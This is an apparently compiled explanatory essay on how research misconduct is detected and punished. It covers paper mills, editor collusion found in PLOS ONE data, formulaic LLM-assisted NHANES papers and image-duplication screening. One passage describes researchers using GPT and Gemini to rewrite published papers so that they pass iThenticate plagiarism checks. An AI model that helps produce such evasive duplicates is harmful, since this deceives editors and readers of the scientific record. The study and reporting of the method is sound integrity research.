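# Research integrity enforcement as a precedent for accountability in AI-generated science

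## Background: who checks published science and who can punish

Research integrity enforcement means finding scientific papers that are wrong or dishonest, correcting the published record and penalising the people responsible. Journals, universities, funders and unpaid readers share this work, and none of them can do all of it. They designed their procedures for papers written by people. Researchers now also use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, to write and edit prose, code and references, and some hand most of a study to an AI system. Whether these groups can still hold anyone accountable in that case depends on what each can see and whom it can punish.

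Roughly in the order in which a paper meets them, the parties are these:

| Party | What it is placed to judge | Heaviest sanction | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Whether the study happened as described | Withdrawing their own paper | Themselves |
| Editor | Whether the findings are reliable | Rejection before publication, retraction after | The paper and its authors |
| Peer reviewers | Whether the methods and argument hold up on the page | Advice to reject | The manuscript |
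| Publisher | How its journals are run | Dismissing an editor, closing a journal | Editors and journals |
| Author's institution | Whether someone committed misconduct | Dismissal | The researcher |
| Funder | Whether grant holders kept to their terms | Loss of funding | The researcher, sometimes the institution |
| Indexing database | Whether a journal keeps up its standards | Deindexing | The journal and everyone who publishes in it |
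| Outside readers | Anything visible in the published paper | Loss of reputation | Anyone |

### From submission to publication

The authors do the research, write it up and choose a journal. Many also post a preprint, a version put online before journal review, on a server such as arXiv. Authors hold nearly all the evidence. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, investigators have a duty to keep their primary data and analytic procedures for at least ten years. Some journals ask for the data or for a reanalysis by an independent statistician. At other journals, the editor works from the manuscript alone.

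The editor is responsible for everything the journal publishes. An editor can reject a manuscript without sending it to reviewers, go against the reviewers' advice, and reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity. At some large publishers, software screens the manuscript before the editor reads it. According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, Springer Nature's tools search for plagiarism, manipulated images and strange paraphrases, such as "unrefined information" instead of "raw data".

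If a manuscript gets past the journal's editor, it usually goes to peer review, where experts who are mostly not on the journal's staff critically assess it. *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*, an article republished by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes reviewers as volunteers who typically assume the research is real and so don't look for fraud. In their 2018 report *Research integrity*, British MPs likewise said that detecting fraud is not the purpose of peer review.

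A dishonest author loses little when a journal rejects a paper. ICMJE asks editors to keep even the receipt of a manuscript confidential unless someone alleges fraud, so the next journal usually doesn't learn of the rejection. Bodo Stern, a former editor of the journal *Cell*, argues in the GIJN article that bad papers eventually get published if their authors keep submitting them, and that publishers are biased towards accepting them because their customers pay them for accepting papers. Some publishers now share information about suspect manuscripts through a common platform, the STM Integrity Hub, which should close part of this information gap.

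### After publication

Readers find many of the problems that editors and reviewers miss. Steven Zielske, a scientist at Wayne State University in Detroit, and the oncologist Frank Cackowski followed up a 2018 paper in the *American Journal of Cancer Research* that suggested a link between a little-known molecule, SNHG1, and a chain of reactions in cancer cells. They found no link in their experiments. Zielske also noticed that two graphs in the paper, supposedly showing results for different cell lines, were identical. In 2020 he reported the identical graphs anonymously on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, and wrote to the journal's editor. The journal retracted the paper, citing "falsified materials and/or data".

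People who habitually check many papers this way are called sleuths, and most are unpaid volunteers. They can publicly embarrass an author, a journal or a university but cannot make any of them act, so nearly everything that happens after a PubPeer comment depends on the editor.

Editors can choose from a few kinds of notice. A correction deals with a small error that leaves the conclusions standing. An expression of concern warns readers of serious doubts about a paper that the editor does not yet have enough information to settle. A retraction tells readers that they should no longer rely on a paper, which stays online with a label on it. The *Retraction guidelines* (2025) of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, state that the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Authors still feel it as a punishment. *Corrections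 and Retractions* (November 2026), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concludes among other things that the process needs destigmatising.

COPE also wants the editor to make the final decision, with the publisher's support, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. This is meant to keep the publisher's business interests out of the decision. The publisher has power over its staff and journals. The National Academies, for example, recommend that publishers monitor their editors and dismiss those who commit editorial misconduct.

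Journal editors usually cannot find out who did what. *Guidance for researchers on retractions in academic journals* (2017), from the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), an advisory body, explains that editors in most cases lack access to all the evidence and that journals have neither the resources nor the standing to investigate. The author's employer, normally a university, is responsible for investigating. In Britain, according to the UKRIO statement quoted in the UK Parliament report, the employer also takes any remedial action, and funders use their contracts to make sure it does both. In the United States, according to the National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), an institution must report to the agency that funded the work once an initial inquiry finds enough evidence for a full investigation. If the investigation finds misconduct, the university can dismiss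 the researcher, and the funder can end the grant or refuse the next one.

Misconduct has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. US rules define it as fabrication (inventing data), falsification (altering data or how they are reported) or plagiarism, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Definitions elsewhere differ somewhat. For example, ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* also includes purposeful failure to disclose relationships and activities, such as financial ties.

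Guidance differs on whether an editor should wait for a university's investigation before retracting a paper. ICMJE's sequence suggests waiting, since the editor finds out how the investigation ended and retracts if it proved misconduct. COPE's 2025 guidance says a pending institutional investigation should not hold up a retraction. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, welcomed the change but wanted COPE to state it more clearly, since Grey thinks editors can decide most cases without the university. The National Academies now recommend keeping the journal's and university's inquiries separate while the people running them share information. That seems right, because an editor needs to know only whether the findings are reliable, and in a case like the SNHG1 paper the editor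 can largely judge that from the duplicated graphs. Intent takes much longer to establish, and readers go on using the paper in the meantime.

The sanction publishers seem to fear most is deindexing, when the operator of a database such as Web of Science or Scopus removes a journal from its list. Universities treat the listed journals as respectable, so papers in a deindexed journal often stop counting towards jobs and promotions, and researchers send their work elsewhere. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies corruption in academia, told Horizons that submissions to the Swiss publisher MDPI fell markedly after several of its journals were deindexed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Putting Research Integrity Checks Where They Belong* (2024) similarly describes a deindexed journal losing its Impact Factor (a citation score that authors care about) and receiving fewer submissions,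 "at least for a while". Retraction barely hurts a journal by comparison. A witness who works with publishers told the British MPs that having to retract a paper is "about as bad as it gets for them", and not enough of a threat to justify spending heavily on image checks. But deindexing affects every author in the journal, including the honest ones.

### Nobody is in charge

No single body oversees all of these parties. COPE and ICMJE write guidance, but neither can order a university to investigate or a database to delist a journal.

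The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Cares About Publication Integrity* (2022) describes a doctor whom a medical regulator barred from clinical practice and reinstated two years later. Journals had retracted four of the doctor's papers, but at least 112 others stayed in the literature with no indication of whether they were reliable. A co-author of one of them believed that the journal had already retracted it. The universities concerned did not investigate the papers, and the medical college held that information from outside its own disciplinary proceedings was not its responsibility. Each of these bodies could more or less defend its position.

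The law covers only some publishing misconduct. Paper mills sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or places on a paper's author list, to researchers who need publications. They have grown into an industry, yet Abalkina points out that in many countries it is not illegal to buy a ready-made paper or a co-authorship.

### Unreliable, fabricated, undisclosed

Arguments about bad papers, and about AI-made papers especially, tend to run together three different faults.

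A paper is unreliable when readers cannot depend on its findings. The causes COPE recognises include misconduct, honest error and naive mistakes. Suppose a team pools the results of a dozen published trials, and journals later retract several of them. The team did nothing wrong, but its conclusion now rests partly on retracted data. That is a ground for retraction under COPE's criteria, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*.

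A paper is fabricated when someone invented what it reports. A mill might sell a cell-biology paper for which nobody ever grew any cells. The claim in such a paper could even turn out to be true, by luck, but the paper would still be no evidence for it. (The SNHG1 journal spoke of falsification, which is a close relative. From outside, a reader looking at two identical graphs can rarely tell which of the two it was.)

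Another problem is concealment, where authors hide how they made a paper. A chemist might run every experiment honestly, have an LLM write the discussion section, and not disclose this to a journal that asks. The findings are as good as they would have been otherwise, but under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". COPE lists undisclosed AI involvement, along with paper mills and identity theft, as a kind of misrepresentation that warrants retraction, so an editor following COPE could retract a paper whose results nobody doubts.

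Readers who notice a problem in a paper have to work out which fault caused it. In November 2025 *Scientific Reports* published an article on autism with an infographic that contained invented words such as "Medical frymbial" and a bicycle marked "score 0.93". The picture was obviously AI-generated and unchecked, and a disclosure statement would not have made it any better. But it doesn't show whether the authors invented their data.

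The National Academies faced the same questions about their own report on retractions. They paused its release after learning that some references gave the wrong first names for authors, the kind of error that makes people suspect an LLM was used. According to their *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), staff confirmed that the publications existed and supported the text. They then ran an AI-detection tool over the body of the report, and the tool flagged nothing. Passing one check would not have resolved the concern behind the other.

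### How much of the work the AI did

"Made with AI" covers everything from a grammar check to a study with almost no human involvement, so it helps to split that range into four levels.

The mildest form of AI help with writing is polishing, where the AI tidies text the author has written. Authors describe this in phrases like "light language editing, readability polishing", a statement collected in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026). The next level is drafting, where the AI writes passages and the author revises them. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* treats all help with the text as a single level, whereas *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) separates language support from "drafting or rewriting text". The distinction is worth keeping because a drafting tool can introduce a claim that the author never made.

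AI begins to affect the findings themselves when it analyzes data. It may write the code that processes the measurements, suggest how to present them, or interpret the results. In the last step, an AI research agent runs the study, carrying out several stages with little human direction. One statement in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* credits AI with "research ideation and execution".

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a finer scale of five levels, from L0 (ordinary human research) to L4 (AI-autonomous research), based on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to declare a result valid. At L2 the AI already does substantial parts of the research, sometimes across many steps, but people still verify the results and answer for them. It is useful to ask of any paper whether people did this, since an AI system can do much of the work without changing who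 is accountable, provided that somebody verified the results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) makes a related argument about writing, that current models are fluent at every level of autonomy, so what matters is how much of the author's own judgement about evidence and argument remains.

A reader outside the project often can't place a paper on any of these scales. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* found statements containing the phrases "assist with writing this paper" and "data generation." The first could mean fixing commas or helping with the research, and the second doesn't specify which data or for what purpose.

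### Why older cases are evidence about AI-made papers

The older cases are useful mainly because an editor is in much the same position with a paper-mill manuscript as with a careless AI-run study. Either way, the text is fluent, the listed authors may have no idea where the results came from, and the editor cannot see the laboratory. The two groups of papers also overlap, since mills already use generative AI. If editors and universities were slow to deal with papers that the named authors had bought, there is little reason to expect them to act faster when the authors only prompted an AI to produce the work.

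But the comparison could fail in several places. Misconduct rules depend on what a person knew or recklessly ignored. Someone who buys a paper knows they bought it, whereas a researcher who trusts a number that an AI system made up may be sincere. The signs that exposed older fakes, like Zielske's identical graphs, often come from copying, and an AI system can draw a new false graph every time. The most awkward difference is that AI-run research can be good, which no one would expect of a paper mill's output. Evidence that a paper came from a mill is close to evidence that it is worthless, but an editor who learns that an AI system did the work still has to check the findings.

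## How paper mills make and place papers

Paper mills exist because many universities and governments count publications when they decide whom to promote or pay. In Egypt, a candidate for full professor needs at least five publications in two years. *An Investigation Showing How Fake Academic Papers Contaminate Scientific Literature* (Joelving, Labbé and Cabanac, 2025) reports that papers in journals listed in Scopus or Web of Science earn extra points, and that the assessors don't examine them any further. Norway's government has funded universities and hospitals according to how much their staff publish and where, a practice it decided to cut back starting in 2025.

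The quota applies whether or not the researcher has the means to do research. A physician in Cairo described running an entire clinical trial alone for a PhD, from buying the medication to paying the journal's fee, work that whole teams do in richer countries. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write theirs, or writing for others. That figure combines mills' customers with people who did a colleague a favour, so it is better evidence of how normal the practice is than of how many residents pay mills.

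### Making the paper

The simplest method is to alter a legitimate study. The Cairo physician said people change the disease or the type of surgery and slightly modify the numbers.

Mills also reuse images. In 2020 the sleuth Elisabeth Bik and three pseudonymous colleagues exposed a Chinese mill and found 76 compromised papers in one Taylor & Francis journal. Sabina Alam, who directs publishing ethics at Taylor & Francis, said the publisher first realised then that "stock images essentially were being used to represent experiments".

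In a *PNAS* study, Richardson and colleagues looked for traces of such image banks across the literature. They used PubPeer reports of duplicated images to link papers that shared a picture. They kept only clusters of at least 30 papers in which five randomly chosen links all involved an image shared between papers. This left 2,213 papers with 4,188 links between them, in 20 clusters, the largest of which had 622 papers.

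Nearly every tightly linked group of papers with shared images was concentrated in a few years and a few publishers, far more than random shuffling would produce. A mill would leave this pattern if it kept a bank of images, wrote papers in batches and sent each batch where it could get it accepted. If individual cheats had copied images from wherever they found them, the papers would probably be scattered across years and publishers. The way volunteers searched may have exaggerated the pattern somewhat, since someone who finds a reused image is likely to search the same journal for more.

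Journals had retracted 34.1% of the 2,213 papers. This is a low figure, because when the same image appears as the result of two different experiments, at least one of the papers misreports what happened.

Mills seem to prefer certain topics. Richardson and colleagues compared six neighbouring fields of RNA biology. Correction rates were similar in all six, between 1.5% and 2.5%, which suggests that readers re-examine papers about equally often in each. But the retraction rate was about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and highest, at around 4%, for papers on long noncoding RNAs, the family that includes SNHG1. Many long noncoding RNAs are little studied, and a writer can pair each with one cancer after another. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Australia and a co-author of the study, closed a laboratory in 2017 because the genes it worked on had attracted so many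 fake papers.

### Selling the author slots

A mill usually advertises a title and sells each position on the author list separately. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina (2026), in *BuyTheBy*, collected 18,710 advertisements that seven mills had posted on their websites or on the messaging app Telegram. The median price was 788 US dollars for first authorship and 420 for fifth. First authorships ranged from 57 to 5,631 dollars. The medians for the first five positions add up to roughly 3,000 dollars per paper.

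Customers seem to care more about which index lists a journal than which journal it is. Four of the seven businesses never name the journal but often describe its standing, for example as "Scopus Q1", meaning the top quarter of journals in its field. About 12,000 of the advertisements mention Scopus. When sellers name a publisher, it is most often Elsevier, the engineering society IEEE or Springer Nature.

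These are sellers' claims. Earlier research traced some mill advertisements to published articles, but Richardson and colleagues did not try to do so for their collection. Mills change the text after advertising it, to stop people from tracing the finished paper, and often publish somewhere other than the advertised journal. One business noticed that researchers were watching its website and added 17,763 fake contracts, with titles derived from published articles, a price of zero and no working purchase button. The seven businesses are the ones whose advertisements were easy to collect, so 788 dollars is not an estimate of the worldwide price.

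### Getting the paper accepted

Some mills submit to many journals to see which will accept their papers. "What they're trying to do is find a gate," Alam said, and once they are in, they flood the journal. Alam's team found nearly 1,000 manuscripts that showed signs of coming from a mill at one Taylor & Francis journal.

Others approach the editor. João de Deus Barreto Segundo manages six journals at a medical school in Salvador, Brazil. An administrator at an Iraqi university offered him $500 for each accepted paper, and the editor of an Egyptian journal offered to send him papers for a 30% commission on their fees. Both offers concerned a journal that Scopus had recently listed. The Egyptian editor said he had sent the same proposal to some 280 journals. The administrator denied any improper intent and said the money was meant for publication fees, which the Brazilian journal doesn't charge.

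Letters like these show that people try to recruit editors. To find out whether any editors cooperate, Richardson and colleagues studied *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each paper. Since 2006, 18,329 editors had accepted 276,956 papers, of which PLOS later retracted 702. The researchers also looked at comments on PubPeer, which 2,241 of the papers had received.

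An editor who accepts hundreds of papers will probably let a bad one through eventually, so a single retraction proves little. The researchers therefore used a Poisson binomial test to calculate how often luck alone would give each editor at least as many retractions as the editor had. They set each paper's chance of retraction to the retraction rate for its year, then combined those chances across all the papers the editor had accepted. For example, if an editor accepted 100 papers in years from which PLOS later retracted one paper in 400, luck would usually produce no retractions, and it would produce five or more less than once in 100,000 tries.

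Among more than 18,000 editors, a few will look suspicious by chance. Richardson and colleagues therefore applied a standard correction, set so that no more than about one in twenty flagged editors should be a false alarm. They flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for PubPeer comments, with some overlap. They also ran the test on authors to find people whose papers went to flagged editors more often than chance would explain.

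Combining these grounds gave 45 suspect editors. They made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the papers, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Nearly 6% of the papers they handled were retracted, compared with less than 0.2% of those handled by other editors.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers used retractions to identify many of the 45. The test also treats each retraction as a separate event, but PLOS often retracted papers in batches, so the test probably overstates how unlikely the gap is to be due to chance. But neither point explains how the editors dealt with each other. Twenty-five of the 45 had written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023 and employed in four countries, sent most of its submissions to fellow members. PLOS has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices that mention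 concerns about "authorship, competing interests, and peer review".

The evidence about authors is more limited. The researchers could reliably identify only 8.8% of *PLOS ONE* authors, and among them found 21 whose papers went unusually often to editors flagged for retractions. Authors can recommend an editor, so they can easily steer a paper to one and may do so innocently. Fast acceptance was also weak evidence. A test based on acceptance within 30 days of submission identified 88 editors but only seven authors, and the journal once encouraged editors to be quick.

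This evidence does not show that any editor took money. Richardson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a commercial mill was behind a group or its members were just approving each other's work without proper scrutiny.

The same test also picked out 53 editors at ten Hindawi journals. In *Scale and Resilience in Organizations Enabling Systematic Scientific Fraud*, a summary for a congress on peer review, Richardson, Hong and colleagues report that it picked out 205 IEEE conferences when they treated each conference as one editor. IEEE told Retraction Watch that it believes its checks catch almost all papers that fall short of its standards. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'* (2025) that PLOS was in the study partly because it names its editors and lets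 anyone download its articles in bulk. Few journals do both, so outsiders can't run the test on the rest.

### Moving on when a journal is deindexed

Brokers connect the people who produce papers with the journals that publish them. One broker, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), offers journal publication, conferences and thesis writing, and its website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Using archived copies of the site, Richardson and colleagues found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and that 188 different journals appeared on it in all. Seventeen of them appear to be hijacked journals, which are once-legitimate titles over which a mill has taken complete editorial control.

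The papers often don't fit the journals that publish them. One article on roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal about HIV/AIDS care. In five journals the researchers examined in detail, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles were unrelated to the journal's stated subject.

Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered that year. These numbers can't settle whether ARDA's papers ruined the journals or ARDA had picked journals that were already in decline. After Scopus deindexed a group of ARDA's journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed all of them from its website in May 2021 and listed new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this journal hopping.

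Deindexing, the sanction that publishers fear most, therefore has little effect on the broker, which only has to update its website. ARDA is a single case, but some other journals that such businesses appear to target have grown suddenly, which is consistent with wider hopping between journals. Deindexing is also too rare to keep up. Web of Science and Scopus each remove around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

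### How much there is and how fast it grows

Richardson and colleagues combined several experts' lists of suspected mill papers, 32,786 in all, and compared the growth of these papers with the growth of the checks on them.

| Papers | Time to double | Growth over six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | about 3.5-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | about 3.2-fold |
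| All papers | 15 years | about 1.3-fold |

If mill papers kept doubling every 1.5 years and retractions every 3.3 years, then after six years there would be 16 times as many mill papers but less than four times as many retractions. The number of mill papers per retraction would have grown more than fourfold.

These trends may not hold. The paper warns that changes in how hard people look for fraud, and in which fields, can create false trends, and that large-scale fraud may always have existed and only now be coming to light. Suspected papers get onto these lists because someone searched for a particular sign, and a new search method can add thousands at once. The 16-fold figure is therefore less secure than the overall number, which is more likely to be too low, since most experts think the great majority of mill papers have gone undetected. The paper also extrapolated the trends from 2020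 onwards, so the growth it measured came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the researchers could match to a record in a large open index. The researchers expect that only about 25% of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted and only about 10% will ever be in a deindexed journal. They mainly propose giving detection, investigation and punishment to separate bodies with no stake in the outcome, because mills offer editors money and universities have an interest in clearing their own staff.

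Estimates of the share of papers that come from mills vary widely. Publishers told Joelving and colleagues that about 2% of submissions at most journals are probably fake. An analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers put the share between 2% and 46%, depending on the journal, and Wiley said its detection tool flags up to one in seven submissions. These figures cover manuscripts that journals may still reject. Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies sells detection tools, estimates that mills produced up to 2% of all papers published in 2022 and about 3% of those in biology and medicine. In an interview (Craig, *John Ioannidis*), the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis cited a study that put entirely fake papers at 5.8% of biomedical publications in 2023.

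Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a mill paper, and a tool's flag doesn't prove that a paper came from a mill. Differences between journals and fields probably matter more than any average. Byrne thinks mills produced more than half of the papers on noncoding RNA in some cancers.

### What generative AI changed

Paper mills built their business on templates, copied images and paid intermediaries. Generative AI made writing cheaper and copying much harder to detect. The best-documented example involves papers that contain no fake data.

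The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines Americans and takes laboratory samples, in two-year rounds that each aim for about 10,000 people. The latest round covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the results, and free software packages load them into an analysis program, so a mill does not need to invent a study. According to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025), data from such a respected source can also give a paper "instant credibility".

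Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that linked one factor in NHANES to one health condition. They found 341, published between 2014 and 9 October 2024. The number rose from about four a year until 2021 to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024. The papers follow much the same method. Each tests whether a factor, such as vitamin D, is associated with a condition, such as depression, and reports the result. Changing the factor or the condition produces another paper.

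By the usual standard, scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests 100 factors that have nothing to do with depression should therefore expect about five "significant" links. A team that tested all 100 in one study would use a stricter threshold, but nobody does so when 28 papers each report one link. Suchak and colleagues collected the 28 papers on depression, treated them as a single study and applied a strict correction. Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because the correction counted only published links, not those that people tested and dropped.

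Many authors also used only some of the survey years. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten left out available data. Two of them studied the index's link with diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. An author may have a good reason for choosing a period, but trying several gives more chances of a significant result, and readers can't tell which happened if the paper doesn't explain the choice.

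AI's contribution to the surge is less certain than the surge itself, because Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for AI-written text. The count had already jumped to 33 in 2022, and nearly all of that year passed before ChatGPT was released, so the ready-made data packages and the spread of the recipe must explain part of the surge.

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, offer more direct evidence of what an LLM adds. They found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's pairing of factor and condition in the same population. One pairing, an antioxidant score and chronic kidney disease, appeared six times in a year. Duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, about 17 times as many, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

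The team then tried making duplicates of published papers. They asked GPT and Gemini models to rewrite the text, changed the group of people supposedly studied, and adjusted the numbers to match. Each manuscript took about two hours. They ran the three manuscripts through iThenticate, a plagiarism checker that major publishers use, and no single source matched more than 5% of any text, the level at which an editor might start to worry. The trial was small, the researchers had to correct errors by hand, and they don't claim that their manuscripts would have got past a careful editor. But a mill whose text fails the check can ask the model for another version.

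The practice has since spread well beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that mention any of 36 health datasets and projected each dataset's 2014–2022 trend forward. The 2025 count exceeded the forecast's margin of error for nine datasets, including the UK Biobank, the Global Burden of Disease study and the American register of suspected drug side effects. Those nine appeared in 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast and three times the 2022 total. The number of genomics papers, which the team used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold.

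Titles became more alike too. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of death records and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from about 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Authors with Chinese affiliations accounted for most of the growth across the nine datasets, but papers using TriNetX, a commercial database of patient records, grew mainly in the United States, from 205 to 1,309. Many of these came from medical schools and were aimed at conferences.

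NHANES papers rose above their trend in 2023 and drug side-effect papers in 2024, while the largest jump for CDC WONDER came in 2025. This staggered growth resembles journal hopping, except that Spick and colleagues saw no sign of anyone abandoning the older datasets. They acknowledge that the number of papers can also grow for good reasons. The UK Biobank, for instance, has released new data over the years.

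### Real data, doubtful findings

An editor may struggle to say what is wrong with one of these papers. The survey took place, the participants exist, and anyone who runs the same analysis on the same years should get the same number. Asking for the raw data might expose an invented study, but it exposes nothing here. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) describes the problem as circular, because open data are both a defence against AI-made fraud and the material for mass-produced papers.

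The fault may not be visible in any single paper. A link between a blood marker and depression is a respectable result if the researchers had a reason to test it and close to worthless if it was one of the few positive results in 200 attempts, but the two papers would look the same. Three of the NHANES papers reported that vitamin D is associated with depression. Another team analyzed the same survey more thoroughly and found that the link disappeared after allowing for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues count about 30 citations for the three papers and two for the one that corrects them.

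Editors also cannot easily tell who made a paper. Suchak and colleagues decline to blame mills for any individual manuscript, and Spick and colleagues say outsiders can hardly distinguish a mill from many separate people using LLMs. Maupin and colleagues first write that they see no plausible explanation for the duplicates other than concealed common authors, but later concede that researchers new to a field might use an LLM to write such papers without knowing of the earlier ones. The concession seems right, since there are few recipes and many people now have the tools. The finding is equally weak either way, but authors who bought the paper from a mill lied about writing it, whereas a doctor who made it with an LLM in an evening may have broken no rule except perhaps one on disclosure.

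Some publishers have stopped trying to sort these cases. After the surge became public, PLOS and Frontiers announced that they would no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone (Ide and Nakayama, 2026, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*). Frontiers asks for new experiments or extra data from the authors' own institution. It rejected more than 12,000 simple open-data manuscripts in a year, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES (康, 2026, *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, citing MedPage Today). Spick and colleagues suggest going further and treating any simple association in an open dataset as already public, and so not worth a paper.

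This approach spares editors from having to prove anything about the authors, but it also turns away honest researchers who have a good question and no laboratory, some of the people open data were meant to help. The *Journal of Global Health* instead asks authors to explain five aspects of their analysis, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) objects that an AI system can write those explanations too.

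## Checking one paper: images, numbers and wording

The mass-produced open-data papers use real numbers, so a reader can't catch them by finding something false on the page. Invented results are often easier to catch, because a forger who never did the experiment has to copy or make up the images, averages and text, which may leave traces that a reader can find in the published PDF. But hurried and disorganised scientists leave many of the same traces.

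### Images used twice

Many of these checks concern Western blots, which biologists use to show how much of a certain protein a sample contains. The protein appears as a dark horizontal band, and a darker band generally means more protein. A blot often takes several days to make and looks much like any other, so it is tempting to reuse an old one.

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) reports improper image duplication in 782 of 20,621 papers, or 3.8%. The papers all mentioned Western blots and appeared in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Bik checked their photographs by eye, and a paper counted only if Casadevall and Fang both agreed.

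In 230 of these, the same picture appeared twice, unchanged, as the result of different experiments. Bik and colleagues thought these cases were the most likely to be honest errors, because an author who means to insert two similar pictures can easily insert one of them twice. In 356 papers the copy was shifted, rotated or flipped, and in 196 someone had altered the image itself, for example by copying a band from one lane to another. Those changes take some effort, which makes misconduct more likely, but the researchers could not establish intent. A shifted copy can also be an honest error, since two photographs of overlapping parts of one slide could be saved under the wrong names.

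They did not count splices, where an abrupt change in the background shows that two lanes were not neighbours on the original gel. The author may only have cut out lanes that didn't matter.

The share of papers with inappropriately duplicated images ranged from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which already inspected figures before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. For 559 of the papers with duplications, Bik and colleagues also checked other papers by the same authors, and in 39% of cases they found at least one more with the same problem. Either carelessness or dishonesty could produce that pattern.

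The survey compared images only within a single paper, so it missed images that came from elsewhere. Software now makes the wider search practical. Imagetwin, which several large publishers use, compares a paper's images with each other and with a database of about 75 million published ones. *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* found duplications in 115 of 715 papers (16%), including 41 that a search by eye had missed.

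The highest rate of problems comes from a team that set out to review animal studies of a kind of brain haemorrhage. They became suspicious because hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, yet doctors have no effective treatment for patients. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) report in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* that 243 of the 608 papers were problematic, nearly all because of their images. In 133 of them, an image overlapped with one in a different paper, which Bik's method could not have revealed. The team cleared seven further papers that had at first looked suspicious, and spotted by eye some duplicates that Imagetwin had failed to flag. Neither checking by eye nor using Imagetwin helps if someone photographs two separate areas of the same tissue and presents them as two different animals.

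The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) used Imagetwin to check 2,627 manuscripts that its 15 journals had accepted in 2023 and 2024. Staff compared each suspect pair of images in Photoshop, which can subtract one image from another, leaving pure black where they are identical. According to Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, 248 manuscripts contained a duplication, and most were unintentional. Authors had forgotten to replace a placeholder, mislabelled a folder, or reused one control image across a large experiment without mentioning it. The journals withdrew acceptance from six manuscripts, whose authors gave no satisfactory explanation or could not produce the original data.

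Among the accepted manuscripts that ASM screened, the duplication rate was 9.4%. Chaturvedi and colleagues put it at 3.9% because they divided by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, and they conclude that it has not risen since Bik's survey. Software also finds duplicates that people miss, so the comparison can't show whether authors have become more or less careful.

### Images with no original

All of these searches detect copying, but a newly generated image has no original to match. Manipulation in Photoshop tends to leave straight lines and repeated patches. With AI-generated images "those hallmarks are gone", the image integrity consultant Mike Rossner told Chemistry World. Bik sees many papers whose blots look unreal but says "there's no smoking gun" to take to an editor, according to The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*.

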